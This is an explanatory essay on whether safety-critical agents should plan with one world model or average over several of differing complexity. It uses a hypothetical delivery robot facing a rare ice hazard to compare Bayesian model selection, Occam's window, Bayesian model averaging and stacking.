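# Keeping several world models of differing complexity for safety-critical decisions

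## World models, their complexity and rare hazards

A world model predicts what follows from an action in a given situation. Robots, self-driving cars and game-playing programs use world models to compare courses of action before taking any of them. Engineers write some by hand from the laws of physics and train others on recorded experience. The models range from a few equations to neural networks that generate video of a street. All of them leave something out. Where the omission can cause an accident, the designer of an agent (the program or machine that acts) can commit to one model or keep several, ranging from crude to detailed. It is hard to say which is safer, especially when the dangerous event is so rare that the agent has never encountered it.

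The idea of a world model is older than AI research. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces it to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who wrote in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives and so react more safely. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on such models, arguing that "the world is its own best model". This is decent advice when a robot can survive bumping into things, but poor advice when a hazard would destroy it, because the robot would have to have the accident to learn about the hazard.

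### Planning by rollout

*General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as any approximation of an environment's transition function whose error stays within some bound. The transition function gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ when the agent takes action a, where a state is a situation that can arise in the environment. A real robot never sees the state directly, so its model must first estimate it from the history of camera images and the robot's own commands. The model then predicts the next state, the next observation and the reward, as Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe in their survey *World Models*.

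To plan, the agent gives the model its estimate of the present state and the first action in a candidate sequence, such as "straight on, straight on, left". The model predicts the next state, which the agent feeds back in with the next action, and so on to the end of the sequence. The resulting series of predicted states is called a rollout. The agent adds up the predicted penalties along the rollout, does the same for other candidate sequences and picks the one with the lowest total. If the model predicts probabilities, the agent runs many rollouts for each candidate and averages the totals. It usually carries out only the first action or two before it observes its surroundings again and replans.

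Small errors accumulate along a rollout because every step after the first starts from a prediction. Searching for a good plan makes this worse, because the search compares many candidates and keeps the one with the best predicted result, which is often a plan the model rates too highly. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, call this model exploitation and describe it as behaviour that earns a high return in the model and a lower one on the real system. A model that misses a hazard is especially open to it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, give the hypothetical case of a robot that has lost track of an obstacle hidden from its view. If the model predicts a clear path and the planner selects it, the robot may have too little time to stop. Some agents learn their behaviour from rollouts beforehand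 instead of planning this way at run time, and that behaviour can keep the model's biases even when the model is no longer in use.

### A delivery robot with three models

In a hypothetical example, a delivery robot makes the same trip repeatedly. It can take a fast route or a slower, safe one that costs 2 units more per trip. A crash costs 100,000 units. The robot has three world models of the fast route.

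- **Model A** treats the grip of the road as constant. In this model the robot never crashes.
- **Model B** is model A plus an ice patch that causes a crash on 1 trip in 1,000.
- **Model C** is a slow physics simulator that computes grip from the weather and the road surface.

If B is right, taking the fast route loses an average of 100 units a trip, fifty times as much as taking the detour. If A is right, every detour wastes 2 units.

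### Complexity and fidelity

A model's complexity is the number of mechanisms and adjustable quantities it contains. By this measure, C is more complex than B, and B is more complex than A. Fidelity is how closely a model reproduces the real system, and higher fidelity usually requires more computation. A more complex model is not necessarily more faithful, though people often speak as if it were.

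Taylor, Louis and Mocko (2025), in *Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation*, give a good counterexample to the assumption that a more detailed model is more accurate. They simulated a vehicle climbing increasingly steep slopes with different tyre models, and compared the steepest climbable slope with the result from the tyre model they trusted most. The result for a plain rigid cylinder differed from this reference by 7.1 per cent. A rigid tyre built from a coarse mesh, which is meant to capture more of the shape, differed by 10.4 per cent, and one with a finer mesh by 5.9 per cent. The reference was another model and not a real vehicle, so the percentages show only how far the simulations differ from one another, but that is enough for a counterexample. Similarly, in curve fitting, a polynomial with many terms can pass closer to noisy measurements than a simple cubic does and still be a worse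 guide to the system that produced them.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that nobody can state a model's fidelity without stating the conditions. Their example is the old approximation that replaces sin(x) with x, which is wrong by less than 0.2 per cent at x = 0.1 and by about 50 per cent at x = 1.5. Model A's accuracy also varies with conditions. If the ice is real, Model A still predicts 999 trips in 1,000 correctly, so any score that averages over trips will rate it very highly. Wang and colleagues propose a stricter standard, decision-critical fidelity, which requires a model to preserve the distinctions that could change which plan is acceptable. Model A fails this standard because it misses the one distinction that matters here, between trips with ice and trips without.

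Demanding high fidelity everywhere takes a lot of computing time. Chaudhuri and Willcox (2026) point out in *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* that estimating a small probability of failure by plain simulation takes thousands of runs or more. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, getting the standard error down to a tenth of the rate takes about 100,000 runs. If one run of model C took a minute, that would be ten weeks of computing. Faster models can help even when their answers are biased, provided their output rises and falls with that of the detailed model.

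### Chance and lack of knowledge

Even if B is right, the robot cannot tell whether its next trip will be the unlucky one. Statisticians call this uncertainty aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance in the world. The robot also does not know whether B is right. That uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it.

Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, separate the two with a standard identity. Write y for the outcome and θ for the hypothesis about how the world works. Then

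Var(y) = E[Var(y | θ)] + Var(E[y | θ]).

The average variance of outcomes within each hypothesis, E[Var(y | θ)], is the part due to chance. The variance between the hypotheses' mean predictions, Var(E[y | θ]), is the epistemic part. For the robot, let y be 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and let A and B be equally probable. The chance part is then about 0.0005 and the epistemic part 0.00000025, about 2,000 times smaller. The choice of route depends on whether the ice exists, but uncertainty about this adds very little to the variance. This is true of rare hazards in general, and it is a reason to be careful with any safety measure based on variance alone.

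Whether uncertainty comes from chance or ignorance depends on the model. Haußmann and colleagues give the example of a die, whose roll is random only for someone who does not track its exact motion. The ice is pure chance in model B, but in model C it follows from last night's rain and this morning's temperature, so the robot can reduce its uncertainty by reading a thermometer. This seems to be some reason to keep a detailed model.

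Neither aleatoric nor epistemic uncertainty covers a hazard that is missing from every model in the set. Models A, B and C, for example, all omit fallen power lines. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) treats this as a third kind, ontological uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the variables and the class of models are adequate. Collecting more of the usual data will not remove it. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that researchers have given "aleatoric" and "epistemic" more meanings than two terms can express. The criticism is fair, but the terms are still useful if one states which models they refer to.

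### Copies of one design, or different designs

An ensemble is a set of models kept and used together. In machine learning, the models nearly always share one design. In the usual method, as Frauenknecht and colleagues describe it, engineers train several neural networks with the same architecture, each on a different random resample of the same data. Each network predicts a bell curve over the next state, and the planner picks one network at random for every step of a rollout. *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (2026) uses a variant in which the planner merges the networks' predictions into a single bell curve instead of picking a network at random.

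Such copies start from different values and are trained on different data, but they share their inputs, their architecture and its limits. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns that copies which converge on similar solutions give low uncertainty estimates even when their common answer is wrong. *Position* (2025), a paper on the gaps in current estimates of epistemic uncertainty, demonstrates this on artificial data. Where the networks were clearly wrong about the true curve, the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low and the error was attributed to noise. Five copies of model A, each fitted to a different sample of dry trips, would give slightly different values for grip, but none would include ice.

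Climate scientists have long distinguished between two kinds of ensemble. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020) separates perturbed-parameter ensembles, which run one model with different parameter values, from multi-model ensembles, whose members use different equations. Several dozen groups around the world now run their own climate models. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), some researchers regard these models as rival working hypotheses with no single best one, and think policy should allow that any credible one may be correct.

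The robot's three models form a set of this second, structural sort. Most experiments on planning with ensembles test copies of one design, so their results apply only indirectly to the robot's problem. If five near-identical networks fail to predict a hazard, that is weak evidence against keeping A, B and C.

### What 3,000 quiet trips show

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that safety-critical events are so rare that most of the available data contain little information about them. They put the rate for human drivers at about one fatal crash per 100 million miles. An agent's general competence does not make up for this lack of information. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent good at a wide range of many-step goals must have learned a world model, and they bound the model's error. But for an event with probability 0.001, and an agent that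 performs perfectly on goals of up to 100 successive steps, the bound guarantees only that the error is below about 0.0045, so a model that gives the event zero probability would still satisfy it.

A model can also include hazards that the agent has never experienced. Waymo (2026), the self-driving car company, adapted a general video model from Google DeepMind to simulate tornadoes, elephants and other things its fleet had never observed. Its announcement does not report how closely the simulated tornado matches a real one. Similarly, someone added the ice patch to model B based on general knowledge of winter roads. Evidence for or against it then has to come from the robot's own record.

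The tool for this is the posterior weight, the probability given to a model after the data have been taken into account. Leave C aside and start A and B at one half each. After each trip, multiply each model's weight by the probability that model gave to what happened, then rescale so that the weights add up to one. Model A gives an uneventful trip on the fast route a probability of 1, and model B gives it 0.999. One quiet trip therefore moves B from 50 per cent to 49.97. After n quiet trips B's weight is

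0.999^n / (1 + 0.999^n).

After 1,000 trips without a crash, B keeps 27 per cent of the weight. After 3,000, the likelihood ratio of B to A, 0.999^3000, has fallen to about 0.050, and B keeps about 4.7 per cent. A single crash would shift all the weight to B, since A gives a crash a probability of zero, but by then the robot would have lost 100,000 units.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains a rule of thumb that medical researchers use in the same situation. If no harm appears among n patients, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability is 3/n. For 3,000 trips without harm, that limit is 1 in 1,000, the same as the rate in model B, so B is only just consistent with the record.

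Both calculations assume that every trip carries the same risk. If all 3,000 trips took place in summer, they provide little evidence about the risk in January. Model C predicts the same quiet trips as A in warm weather, so a record of summer trips cannot be used to distinguish between them. Zidan and colleagues describe the general problem that different models can explain the observed data perfectly and still give different predictions of what would have happened under other actions.

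### Four answers

Whether 4.7 per cent is enough to justify the detour depends on how the robot uses its models to plan. It can choose one model, either the best supported or the simplest adequate one, and plan as if that model were true. It can average over several models, counting each one's predictions in proportion to its posterior weight. It can act on the worst plausible model, choosing the plan that does best under the least favourable model that still has enough weight to consider. Or it can divide the planning, using a simple model to screen many plans and a detailed one to check the few where an error would be serious.

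## The case for choosing one model

It is easy to add mechanisms to a world model, such as an ice patch, a loose paving slab or a stray dog. Each one lets the model explain more possible events, and a record without incidents rarely rules it out. Statisticians who favour choosing one model worry that a set built this way fills up with models that can explain any record but predict poorly, so they want each mechanism to be justified. Engineers who agree usually have more practical reasons, to do with testing and computing time.

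### Overfitting

A model overfits when it fits chance patterns in its data, so that it predicts those data well and new data worse. Raftery (1995), in *Bayesian Model Selection in Social Research*, repeated an experiment by the statistician David Freedman that shows how easily this happens. Raftery filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with random numbers and tried to predict the last column from the other 50, which appeared to explain 60 per cent of its variation. Raftery then kept the 21 columns that passed a loose test of significance and fitted the model again. This time 14 of the 21 passed the usual 5 per cent test, and the model as a whole had a P-value of 0.00001, even though the numbers were random. The psychologists Pitt and Myung accordingly argue that model selection should aim for generalizability, meaning how well a model fits new data.

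Leaving things out also causes errors. The balance between the two is known as the bias-variance tradeoff:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the error that remains after averaging a model's predictions over many data sets, typically because the model is too simple. Variance measures how much the prediction changes when the model is fitted to a different sample. Noise is the error that no model can remove.

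Suppose a delivery robot's stopping distance varies between 20 streets, typically by 0.2 metres from the town's average, and each measurement has a random error of 1 metre. With five measurements per street, a model with a single figure for the whole town has a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 1/100, so its squared error, excluding noise, is 0.05. A model with a separate figure for each street has no bias, but its variance is 1/5. The simple model is false, but by this measure it is four times as accurate as the true one. With 100 measurements per street, the true model is more accurate, with an error of 0.01 compared with about 0.04 for the simple model.

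### A penalty that nobody has to add

A designer could subtract points for complexity by hand. In Bayesian statistics this is unnecessary, because the marginal likelihood already contains a penalty. Mattei (2019), in *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty*, defines it as

p(D | M) = ∫ p(D | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ.

Here D is the data, θ is the set of adjustable quantities of model M, and p(θ | M) is the prior, the plausibility of each setting of θ before the data arrived. The integral averages over all the settings, not just the best-fitting one. A flexible model has many settings, and most of them fit any particular data set badly, which lowers the average. Equivalently, a model's probabilities for all possible data sets must add up to one, so a model that spreads them over many data sets assigns less to each.

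Mattei illustrates this with a single measurement, and the same calculation works for the robot. The robot measures how far it drifts sideways on a straight run, with a random error of 1 cm. In a simple model the true drift is zero, while in a flexible model it is unknown and has a bell-curve prior with a standard deviation of 10 cm. If the robot measures 1 cm, the flexible model can match this by setting the drift to 1 cm, yet the simple model's marginal likelihood is about 6 times as high. If the robot measures 4 cm, the flexible model has the higher marginal likelihood, by a factor of about 270.

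The size of the penalty depends on the prior, which is a weakness. If the designer widens the prior's standard deviation from 10 cm to 10,000 cm, the same 4 cm measurement favours the simple model by about 3 to 1. Statisticians call this the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox. Mattei warns that people often default to very wide priors because such priors seem objective.

The marginal likelihood also measures how well a model predicts. It equals the product of the probabilities the model would have given to each observation, given only the earlier ones. A model with a high marginal likelihood would therefore have predicted the record well overall.

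### The Bayesian information criterion

The integral is often too hard to compute. A common substitute is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = −2 log p(D | θ̂, M) + k log n.

The first term measures misfit. Here θ̂ is the best-fitting setting of the adjustable quantities, and p(D | θ̂, M) is the probability the model gives the data at that setting, so a better fit makes the term smaller. The second term is the penalty for complexity, where k is the number of adjustable quantities and n is the number of observations. Logarithms are natural, and the preferred model is the one with the lowest BIC. Adding an adjustable quantity lowers the BIC only if it multiplies the best-fit probability by more than √n, which is about 32 for 1,000 observations. A BIC gap of 6 between two models corresponds to odds of roughly 20 to 1 in favor of the one with the lower BIC.

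Raftery's main example is a table of fathers' and sons' occupations in 16 countries, with 113,556 cases. One theory is that the pattern of social mobility is the same everywhere. On the scale of the first term, it fits a little worse than a model that reproduces every cell of the table, by 150 points, and a standard significance test rejects it with a P-value of about 10⁻¹²⁰. But the exact model has 16 more adjustable quantities, which add a BIC penalty of 16 × log 113,556, or about 186 points, so the theory has the better score by 36 points. The sociologists who analysed the table had already kept the theory despite the test, because it made sense and its errors were small.

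BIC comes from an approximation that assumes the data determine every parameter. Mattei notes that this assumption fails for deep neural networks, in which many different parameter settings can produce the same predictions. BIC is therefore more reliable for hand-written models such as A and B than for a learned world model with millions of weights.

### Occam's window

*Model Selection and Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Graphical Models* (Madigan and Raftery, 1991) sets out two rules for discarding models, together known as Occam's window. Madigan and Raftery published the rules in a journal in 1994.

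1. Drop any model whose posterior weight is less than 1/20 of the best model's weight.
2. Drop any model that has a simpler model nested inside it with a higher posterior weight.

A model is nested inside another if one can obtain it by removing or fixing some part of the larger one. Model A, for example, is nested inside model B. In symbols, the first rule keeps model Mₖ only if

maxₗ p(Mₗ | D) / p(Mₖ | D) ≤ 20,

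and the second drops Mₖ if some Mₗ that survived the first rule is nested in it and p(Mₗ | D) / p(Mₖ | D) > 1. Analysts can use the first rule alone, which leaves a larger set.

Madigan and Raftery chose the number 20 by analogy with the 5 per cent level in significance tests, without a deeper justification. They wrote that it should depend on the context and mentioned a proposal of 1,000 for forensic evidence in criminal cases. Onorante and Raftery (2018), in *Dynamic Model Averaging in Large Model Spaces Using Dynamic Occam's Window*, report that later users have set the threshold below 1/20, which keeps more models.

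The rules eliminate most models. In a study of American crime rates with 15 possible explanatory variables, Raftery started with 32,768 models. The first rule left 51 of them, and both rules together left 14. On the table of random numbers, the two rules gave a far better answer than the 14 "significant" columns. They left five models of nearly equal weight, one of which had no predictors.

Madigan and Raftery argue that science discards theories that predict much worse than their rivals, so a set that still includes them misrepresents what is uncertain. They do not defend discarding models as a way to save computing time, and they accept that the discarded models may have a large total weight when there are very many of them. Their argument is persuasive for theories that have made bad predictions. It is less persuasive for a hazard that has not had a chance to occur, such as the ice patch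 in model B, but the rules treat both cases in the same way.

Occam's window can leave several models, and Madigan and Raftery average over the survivors. Choosing a single model means taking the best of them. Mattei's analysis suggests that this loses little predictive accuracy when the data are plentiful or one model has nearly all the weight. Otherwise it can mislead. In *Bayesian Model Averaging of Chain Event Graphs for Robust Explanatory Modelling*, Strong and Smith (2022) applied both rules to simulated records of falls among older people, so they knew the process that generated the data. Twenty-five models survived, and the one with the highest weight was not the true one.

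### Testing, computing and responsibility

The engineering case for one model is that the robot is easier to test before release. If the model is fixed, an engineer can work out which plan the robot will choose in any given situation, test that plan, and expect the result to hold next month. With several weighted models, the plan also depends on the weights, which change as the robot gathers data. The robot may avoid a street in March and use it in June although nobody has altered the software. The engineer therefore has to test its behaviour over the whole range of weights it could reach.

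The second consideration is computing time. If the robot has time for 1,000 rollouts per decision, it can compare 1,000 plans with one model but only 100 with each of ten models. The computing time can become extreme when the designer wants a model for every combination of mechanisms. Onorante and Raftery forecast economic output in the euro area from 25 candidate variables, which gives 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible models. They estimate that tracking all of them over 45 quarters would take about 1.5 billion model fits, compared with about 10 million if they kept only 1,000 models at a time. A robot with three models doesn't have this problem unless one of them is as slow as model C.

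Responsibility is also easier to trace with one model. After a crash, an investigator can rerun the model, find the wrong prediction and ask who built the part that produced it. If the robot weighed several models, each may have been defensible on its own, and the fault may lie in the weights or in the rule that combined them. The inquiry is then slower but still possible, since the robot can log every model's prediction.

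These are good reasons, but they support using small, fixed models more than they support using only one. A single neural network with a billion weights is harder to audit than A, B and a modest simulator together, and an engineer could freeze the weights of a set before testing it. Testing a plan against a model also doesn't show what the model omits, so an engineer could correctly verify that the robot never crashes in model A without learning what A leaves out.

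### Keeping only what changes decisions

A small model is easier to accept if its omissions make no difference to the agent. Imagine a version of model C that records whether each of 1,000 paving slabs is wet or dry. It has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states. If the robot's grip, its sensor readings and the way the street dries all depend only on how many slabs are wet, 1,001 states are enough. The designer can merge states that lead to the same observations and rewards with the same probabilities, whatever the agent does next. Computer scientists call this bisimulation. Repeating it until no more states can be merged gives the smallest adequate model that merging can reach. Merging preserves even rare hazards, because a state with ice ahead has a different future from one without, but the original model has to include those hazards.

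Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, allow a model to leave out more. They require only that it give the right values to plans. Their definition uses the Bellman update, a basic step in many planning methods:

T v(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ].

An agent in state s takes the action a that its policy (its rule for choosing actions) prescribes, receives the reward r(s, a) and moves to state s′. A function v assigns each state a number for how good it is to be there. The Bellman update sets the value of s to E[r(s, a) + γv(s′)], where E is the average over chance and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions v if this update gives the same result in both models for every policy and function in those sets.

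A planner that uses only those policies and functions will reach the same conclusions with either model, so the designer can choose the simpler one "without compromises", as Grimm and colleagues put it. They also prove that maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a model, can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available, because it fits the model to predict everything, not just what planning needs. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) develops the idea further and also criticises classical methods for modelling irrelevant parts of the environment. Grimm and colleagues think the principle helps explain the success of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program.

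How much a model can leave out depends on how many uses it has to serve. Adding policies or functions can only reduce the number of equivalent models. In an environment with 100 states and 2 actions, 2 independent policies and 100 independent functions are enough to rule out every transition model except the true one.

The delivery robot shows what can go wrong. Suppose a toll model replaces model B. It has no ice or crashes, and the fast route costs 100 units each time. If the trip ends either way, the average cost is the same as in B, so a planner that minimises average cost makes the same choice with both models. But if the operator also wants to limit the chance of losing 100,000 units on one trip, the fast route passes under the toll model, where that chance is zero.

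Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023) prove in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* that proper value equivalence is enough for planning on average outcomes but not for risk-sensitive planning. They offer two replacements. The first works for every risk measure but is intractable. The second is practical, but the designer must choose the risk measures in advance.

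### Scoring decisions instead of predictions

The main objection to selection is that its criteria ignore what the model is for. Gelman (2016) recalls that in a 1995 reply to Raftery, he and Donald Rubin complained that Raftery "promises the impossible", because nobody can select a model that is adequate for a purpose without considering the purpose. Marginal likelihood and BIC score a model by the probabilities it gave to the observations. Neither gives a crash more weight than a one-minute delay, and neither counts crashes that have not happened, so the model with the best score may still predict crashes poorly.

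As Mattei points out, choosing the most probable model is the best policy on the assumption that every wrong choice is equally bad. That assumption fails for the robot, because wrongly planning with A loses 98 more units per trip than the detour would, while wrongly planning with B wastes only 2.

Defenders of selection can reply that this is a reason to change the criterion, and that the robot can still plan with one model. Kadane and Dickey (1980), in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Simplification of Models*, recommend asking whether a simplification is useful, since nearly every model is known to be false anyway. In the simplest case, with two models and two decisions, their rule is to choose A only if

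p(A | D) / p(B | D) ≥ (loss from choosing A when B is true) / (loss from choosing B when A is true).

For the robot, the right-hand side is 98/2, or 49. After 3,000 quiet trips, the odds on A are only about 20 to 1, so the robot should still plan with model B. *Decision Theoretic Foundations of Graphical Model Selection* (2013) gives an example in which two models are equally probable and the choice between them depends only on the losses.

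This reply answers most of the objection, but it requires the designer to keep both models. Kadane and Dickey show that the odds determine the choice only if the losses are constant within each hypothesis. If the designer is unsure how often the ice causes a crash, the losses become averages that change with the data. The choice can also change when the losses change. If roadworks raise the detour's loss from 2 units to 10, the threshold falls from 49 to 9, and A becomes the right model at the same odds of 20 to 1. So the robot can plan with one model at a time, but in practice this comes close to model averaging.

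### No agent is reliable on every goal

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a result that counts against the hope of finding one model good enough for every purpose. The result applies to a suboptimal agent in an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from any other. The agent chooses its actions deterministically from its current state and its goal, which can be a chain of subgoals of any length. For any proportion below 100 per cent, there is some goal on which the agent's success rate falls short of the best possible rate by more than that proportion. This can happen when small shortfalls compound. An agent that does 99 per cent as well as possible on each step does only about 37 per cent as well on a chain of 100 such steps.

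For a single model, this implies that no amount of testing can show an imperfect agent to be uniformly reliable. Lu and colleagues instead propose certifying the agent's knowledge one transition at a time. They have the agent choose between goals that require a transition to occur different numbers of times in n attempts, and infer from its choices the probability it must be assigning to that transition. If the agent performs perfectly on these goals, the estimate is within 1/(2(n + 1)) of the true probability.

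The verification argument is more modest and more credible if an engineer can certify the few transitions a task depends on and ignore errors elsewhere. Rare hazards remain difficult because the bound requires goals with about 1,000 attempts to distinguish a crash probability of 0.001 from zero, even for a perfect agent. The procedure also checks the agent against the true probability, which nobody knows for a hazard that has never occurred.

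The result does not directly support keeping several models either. The proposition also applies to an agent that plans with a fixed set of models and picks its actions in the same way. It does not apply to an agent that reweights its models as it learns, because that agent's choices depend on its history, but this does not make the agent reliable.

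## The case for averaging over several models

A robot that plans with model A but keeps model B in case the odds or the losses change is already close to averaging. To average, it would use both models in every decision instead of choosing between them. Statisticians who favour averaging think that choosing one model wastes information, especially when there is little evidence and the second-best model predicts a large loss.

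### Bayesian model averaging

The standard version is Bayesian model averaging, which Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, write as

p(Δ | D) = Σₖ p(Δ | Mₖ, D) p(Mₖ | D).

Here Δ is whatever the agent is predicting, such as a crash on the next trip. The posterior weight of the k-th model, p(Mₖ | D), is proportional to its prior probability times its marginal likelihood.

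After 3,000 quiet trips, B has 4.7 per cent of the weight and predicts a crash with probability 0.001, while A predicts no crash. The averaged probability is 0.000047, or about 1 in 21,000. At 100,000 units per crash, the expected loss is 4.7 units on the fast route, compared with 2 on the detour. The robot therefore takes the detour, even though it puts the odds against ice at 20 to 1. It would switch to the fast route once B's weight fell below 2 per cent, after about 3,900 quiet trips. Kadane and Dickey's rule switches to model A at the same point, so the methods agree when there are two models and two routes.

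Yao and colleagues call this kind of averaging optimal if the prior is correct and the true model is in the set. As a thought experiment, suppose 2,000 robots each work in a different town, and half the towns have an ice patch like the one in B. After 3,000 fast trips each, all 1,000 robots in the ice-free towns have a clean record, and so do about 50 of those in the icy towns. A robot with a clean record therefore has about a 5 per cent chance of being in an icy town, which is B's posterior weight. If all 1,050 of these robots take the fast route next, they lose about 5,000 units between them. If they all take the detour, they lose 2,100. Their records are the same, so no rule that uses only the record can do better on average than the detour.

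The argument fails if the share of icy towns isn't one half. If nine towns in ten had ice, about 31 per cent of the clean records would come from icy towns, and a robot that assumed one half would underestimate the danger by a factor of more than six. The argument also requires every town to match either A or B exactly.

### When the true model is missing

Statisticians call a problem M-closed if the true model is in the set of candidate models, and M-open if it is outside the set and nobody can write it down. Modeling a real street is an M-open problem, because no model of a street is exactly right.

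When all the models are imperfect, the weight still concentrates on a single model as data accumulate, rather than settling on a blend. That model is the one closest to the truth by the log score, meaning the one with the highest expected value of log p(y | M) for a new observation y, however small its lead over the others.

Suppose the robot's wheels slip briefly on 30 per cent of trips. One model predicts a rate of 20 per cent and another 40 per cent, so an equal mix of the two would be exactly right. The log score slightly favours the 40 per cent model, at −0.632 per trip against −0.639, and the total gap grows with the number of trips. After 1,000 trips with 300 slips, the odds are about 700 to 1 in favour of that model, and the average weighted by those odds predicts a rate of almost exactly 40 per cent. With 290 slips, which is well within the range of chance, the odds would be about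 26 to 1 in favour of the other model.

In *Bayesian Aggregation*, Yao (2019) calls such results spurious and overconfident, and points out that averaging has by then become selection. The weights are also sensitive to very wide priors because they depend on the marginal likelihood.

Yao and colleagues would ideally avoid the problem by building one larger model that contains the others as special cases. For the robot, this could be a model with an adjustable crash rate, where a rate of zero gives A and a rate of 0.001 gives B. Building one is much harder when one of the original models is a short formula and another is a physics simulator.

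### Stacking

Stacking replaces the question of which model is true with the question of which mix predicts best. Yao and colleagues choose the weights wₖ that maximise

(1/n) Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ), where every wₖ ≥ 0 and Σₖ wₖ = 1.

Here yᵢ is one observation and y₋ᵢ is all the others, so each model predicts each observation after being fitted to the rest. Doing this exactly would require refitting every model n times, but Yao and colleagues estimate the held-out predictions from a single fit of each model.

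Stacking differs from Bayesian averaging mainly in putting the weighted sum inside the logarithm. Bayesian averaging scores each model separately and derives the weights from those scores. Stacking scores the mix as a whole, so a model can receive weight for predicting cases well that the others predict badly. In the example of the slipping wheels, stacking gives each model half the weight and predicts 30 per cent.

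Stacking also handles duplicate models better than Bayesian averaging, because adding copies doesn't change the best mix. Suppose someone adds nine copies of model A to the robot's set and gives all eleven models the same prior probability. After 3,000 quiet trips, Bayesian averaging gives B only 0.5 per cent of the weight, and the robot takes the fast route, although nobody has learned anything new about the road. A careful designer would split A's prior among the copies, but near-copies can be hard to spot.

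A later version, hierarchical stacking, lets the weights depend on the situation. Yao writes the weight of model k as wₖ(x), where x could be the air temperature. The robot could then rely on A in July and on C in January. Separate weights for each situation would be very noisy, so the method pulls them towards a common average unless the data justify a difference. The method still needs some January data.

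Stacking is more dangerous than Bayesian averaging for a hazard that has never occurred. Every quiet trip has probability 1 under A and 0.999 under B, so any weight on B lowers the stacking score. Stacking therefore gives B zero weight after one quiet trip, while Bayesian averaging still gives it 4.7 per cent after 3,000.

### Wildfires, floods and hurricanes

*Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (Bhide, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on models written by AI. It starts from Large Language Bayes, in which a language model reads a description of a prediction problem and writes many candidate models of it as short programs. The original technique fits each program to the data and combines them by Bayesian averaging. We have no reason to expect the true model to be among them.

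Each task was to predict a US county's expected annual loss, in millions of dollars, from wildfire, inland flooding or hurricanes. The loss figures came from the National Risk Index of FEMA, the US disaster agency. For each task, the language model Qwen2.5 Coder 32B wrote 250 programs from the description alone. Bhide and colleagues removed duplicates and programs that did not work, fitted the rest to data from 20 counties and tested the resulting mixes on 10 others.

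They used a modified form of stacking, with a penalty that grows as the weights move away from the Bayesian ones, and tuned the strength of the penalty on validation data. The exact held-out probabilities are too hard to compute for these programs, so they used a lower bound instead.

| Hazard | Top weights, Bayesian averaging | Top weights, stacking | Held-out score, Bayesian averaging | Held-out score, stacking |
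|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238, 0.003 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

The held-out score is based on the log of the probability density the mix gave to the losses in the test counties, so a higher score is better.

Bayesian averaging put practically all the weight on one program with a sample of only twenty counties, which hardly seems enough data to justify such confidence. In the hurricane task, stacking gave almost no weight to the program that Bayesian averaging had favoured, and it predicted the test counties about as well. In the flood task, stacking moved 41 per cent of the weight to a second program and the score stayed the same to three decimal places, which suggests that the two programs make much the same predictions and that spreading weight over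 both adds little variety.

The experiment shows less about rare hazards than its subject suggests. An expected annual loss already averages over quiet years and disasters, so no program had to predict a kind of disaster that was missing from its data. The test sets are small, and the score penalises an underestimated catastrophe no more than an equally improbable small loss. Bhide and colleagues say they have not shown that the stacked weights reflect the true uncertainty. They also say the result depends on how good and how varied the programs are.

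The flood score is also worrying on its own. Even if −370 is the total for all ten counties, the average is −37 per county, which corresponds to a density of about 10⁻¹⁶ per million dollars. One or two badly missed counties could account for most of the total, but both mixes still assigned practically zero probability to some of the losses in the test data, and the new weights did not correct this.

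### Planning for the average

An agent that averages looks for the policy with the best expected return over all its models. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, write this as

max over π of E[ J(π, m) ], with m drawn from the posterior p(m | D).

J(π, m) is the total reward that policy π would earn on average if model m were true. (Worst-case planning replaces the average over models with the minimum.)

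The policy can also respond to what happens during an episode. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, describe the agent's situation as an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observed Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden from the agent, in this case the identity of the true model. Each episode takes place in one model drawn at random from the posterior, and the agent isn't told which one. Ghosh and colleagues prove that if the prior is right, a policy's average return in this POMDP equals its expected return in the real environment.

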